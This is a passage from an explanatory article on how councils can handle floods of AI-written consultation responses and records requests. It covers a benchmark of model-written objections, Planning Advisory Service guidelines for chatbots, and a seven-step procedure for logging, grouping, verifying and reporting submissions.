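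Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim that a person had made, but 65 to 82 percent of their ways of writing and arguing also appeared in human comments. People opposed the proposal outright in 30 percent of their claims and drew on personal experience in about 6 percent. For GPT-5 mini, one of the models, the figures were 5 percent and less than 1 percent. Most of the models agreed most often with government or industry commenters and least often with labour unions, and telling the models to write as a particular kind of person changed this by only a few points.

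GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and its successors may do better. The benchmark also doesn't measure how well AI summarises comments, or what it writes when a resident supplies the points. It does suggest that when a resident simply asks a chatbot to object, the letter will sound authentic but leave out the local detail that would help an officer. The results are also a strong reason not to use a model as a substitute for the public.

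### Guidelines for chatbots to read

The Planning Advisory Service publishes guidelines for AI platforms, meant to improve such letters before anyone sends them. Councils can download the guidelines and add links to their own local plans. A chatbot that follows them asks for the site address and the application's reference number, keeps to matters that planning law allows officers to consider, and leaves out property values. It writes 800 to 1,000 words about an application and says so if it isn't sure that a policy or court case exists. It adds a footer saying that AI helped with the response, and it doesn't produce mass submissions automatically.

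No AI company appears to have said it will follow the guidelines, and a chatbot will see them only if it searches for them or somebody pastes them in. A campaign firm can ignore them. But a council can link to them beside its comment form and suggest that residents give them to their chatbot, which costs nothing and excludes nobody. This should at least reduce the number of invented court cases in submissions, since most people who cite one don't know it is invented.

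The guidelines may also make letters more alike, because they steer every chatbot towards the same headings and policies. PAS does ask platforms to prompt users to edit the text for personal relevance. The council's own page should more directly ask residents to say what they have seen and how the plan would affect them.

### A procedure for a consultation

Suppose a town with two clerks receives 3,000 emails about a rezoning, most of them in the final week. Reading each for ten minutes would take both clerks nearly seven weeks. They could do the following instead.

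1. **Publish the rules before the consultation opens.** The notice should say who can comment, how to do so without a computer, whether the council will use AI to sort responses, and what happens if it can't confirm who sent one. It can ask for a one-page summary at the top of anything long. New rules in the middle of a flood will look like an attack on whichever side is sending the most. The council's lawyer should check the rules first, since an English planning authority can't refuse a valid objection for being too long.
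2. **Log how each submission arrives.** The clerk should record the time, the channel, the sending address and the campaign platform, if there is one. Email headers and server logs contain most of this. It is best to save an untouched copy before anybody redacts or sorts the emails, and to set a date for deleting it.
3. **Separate arguments from totals.** One list contains every distinct point, with an example and an officer's reply. Another contains the counts. For identical comments, GAO notes that federal advisers suggest either publishing a single example or reporting separately how many arrived. A clerk should read all the letters that fit no group, because a new fact is most likely to be there.
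4. **Check a sample of the names.** A hundred is usually enough, as long as the clerk follows up with people who don't answer. An AI-text detector can't replace this step, since it doesn't show whether the named person agreed to the letter.
5. **Tell the decision-makers what nobody has verified.** The report could say that 2,700 of the 3,000 emails came through one platform and that the clerks tried to reach 100 of those senders. If 62 confirmed their email, eight denied sending it and 30 didn't answer, between 8 and 38 of the 100 are false. The report should give that range and say that nobody has checked where the senders live. This should come before any total, because members will remember the total.
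6. **Keep the record open for people wrongly left out.** Authorities in Germany and Japan have dismissed consultation responses in batches, as Schmitz and colleagues report. This saves a lot of work, but a batch can contain a resident who borrowed a neighbour's wording. The clerk should write to everybody whose submission the council sets aside, give the reason and offer a phone number, with enough time to reply before the vote.
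7. **Report impersonation.** When somebody denies sending a submission, the clerk should take a short statement, correct the record and ask what the person really thinks. The evidence should then go to the police or, in the United States, to the state attorney general as well. It should go quickly, because internet companies don't keep connection records for ever. Using AI to write a letter isn't in itself a reason to call anyone.

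The first step takes an afternoon, and it's the only one that a council can't do later. Some councils have started. *Ceredigion council issues warning over AI-generated complaints* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the Welsh council has updated its complaints policy, and Stockport Council's *Using AI to contact the council* asks residents to check that their requests are clear and that they want everything they ask for.

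### Records requests

A clerk can't group records requests in the same way, because each requester is entitled to an answer. But several may want the same documents. If companies ask for a town's spending records every quarter, the clerk can post the records online once and send everyone the link.

For a long AI-written request, the quickest step is often to ask the requester what they want. The ICO says British authorities may politely correct a requester whose chatbot has got the law wrong. Stockport's wording comes from text the ICO offers for any authority to copy. Authorities can also refuse requests meant only to disrupt their work, or a high volume of related requests that a group sends as part of a campaign. They need evidence of this, which the log can help provide.

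Replying with AI may make things worse. Deborah Evans of Lawyers in Local Government told Peters that it "doesn't necessarily work", and requesters can use chatbots to answer a long reply with an even longer one. Vermont's towns want legislators to change the records law instead, but press groups have objected sharply, Newsday reports. Their objection is reasonable, since limits on requests can also affect reporters.
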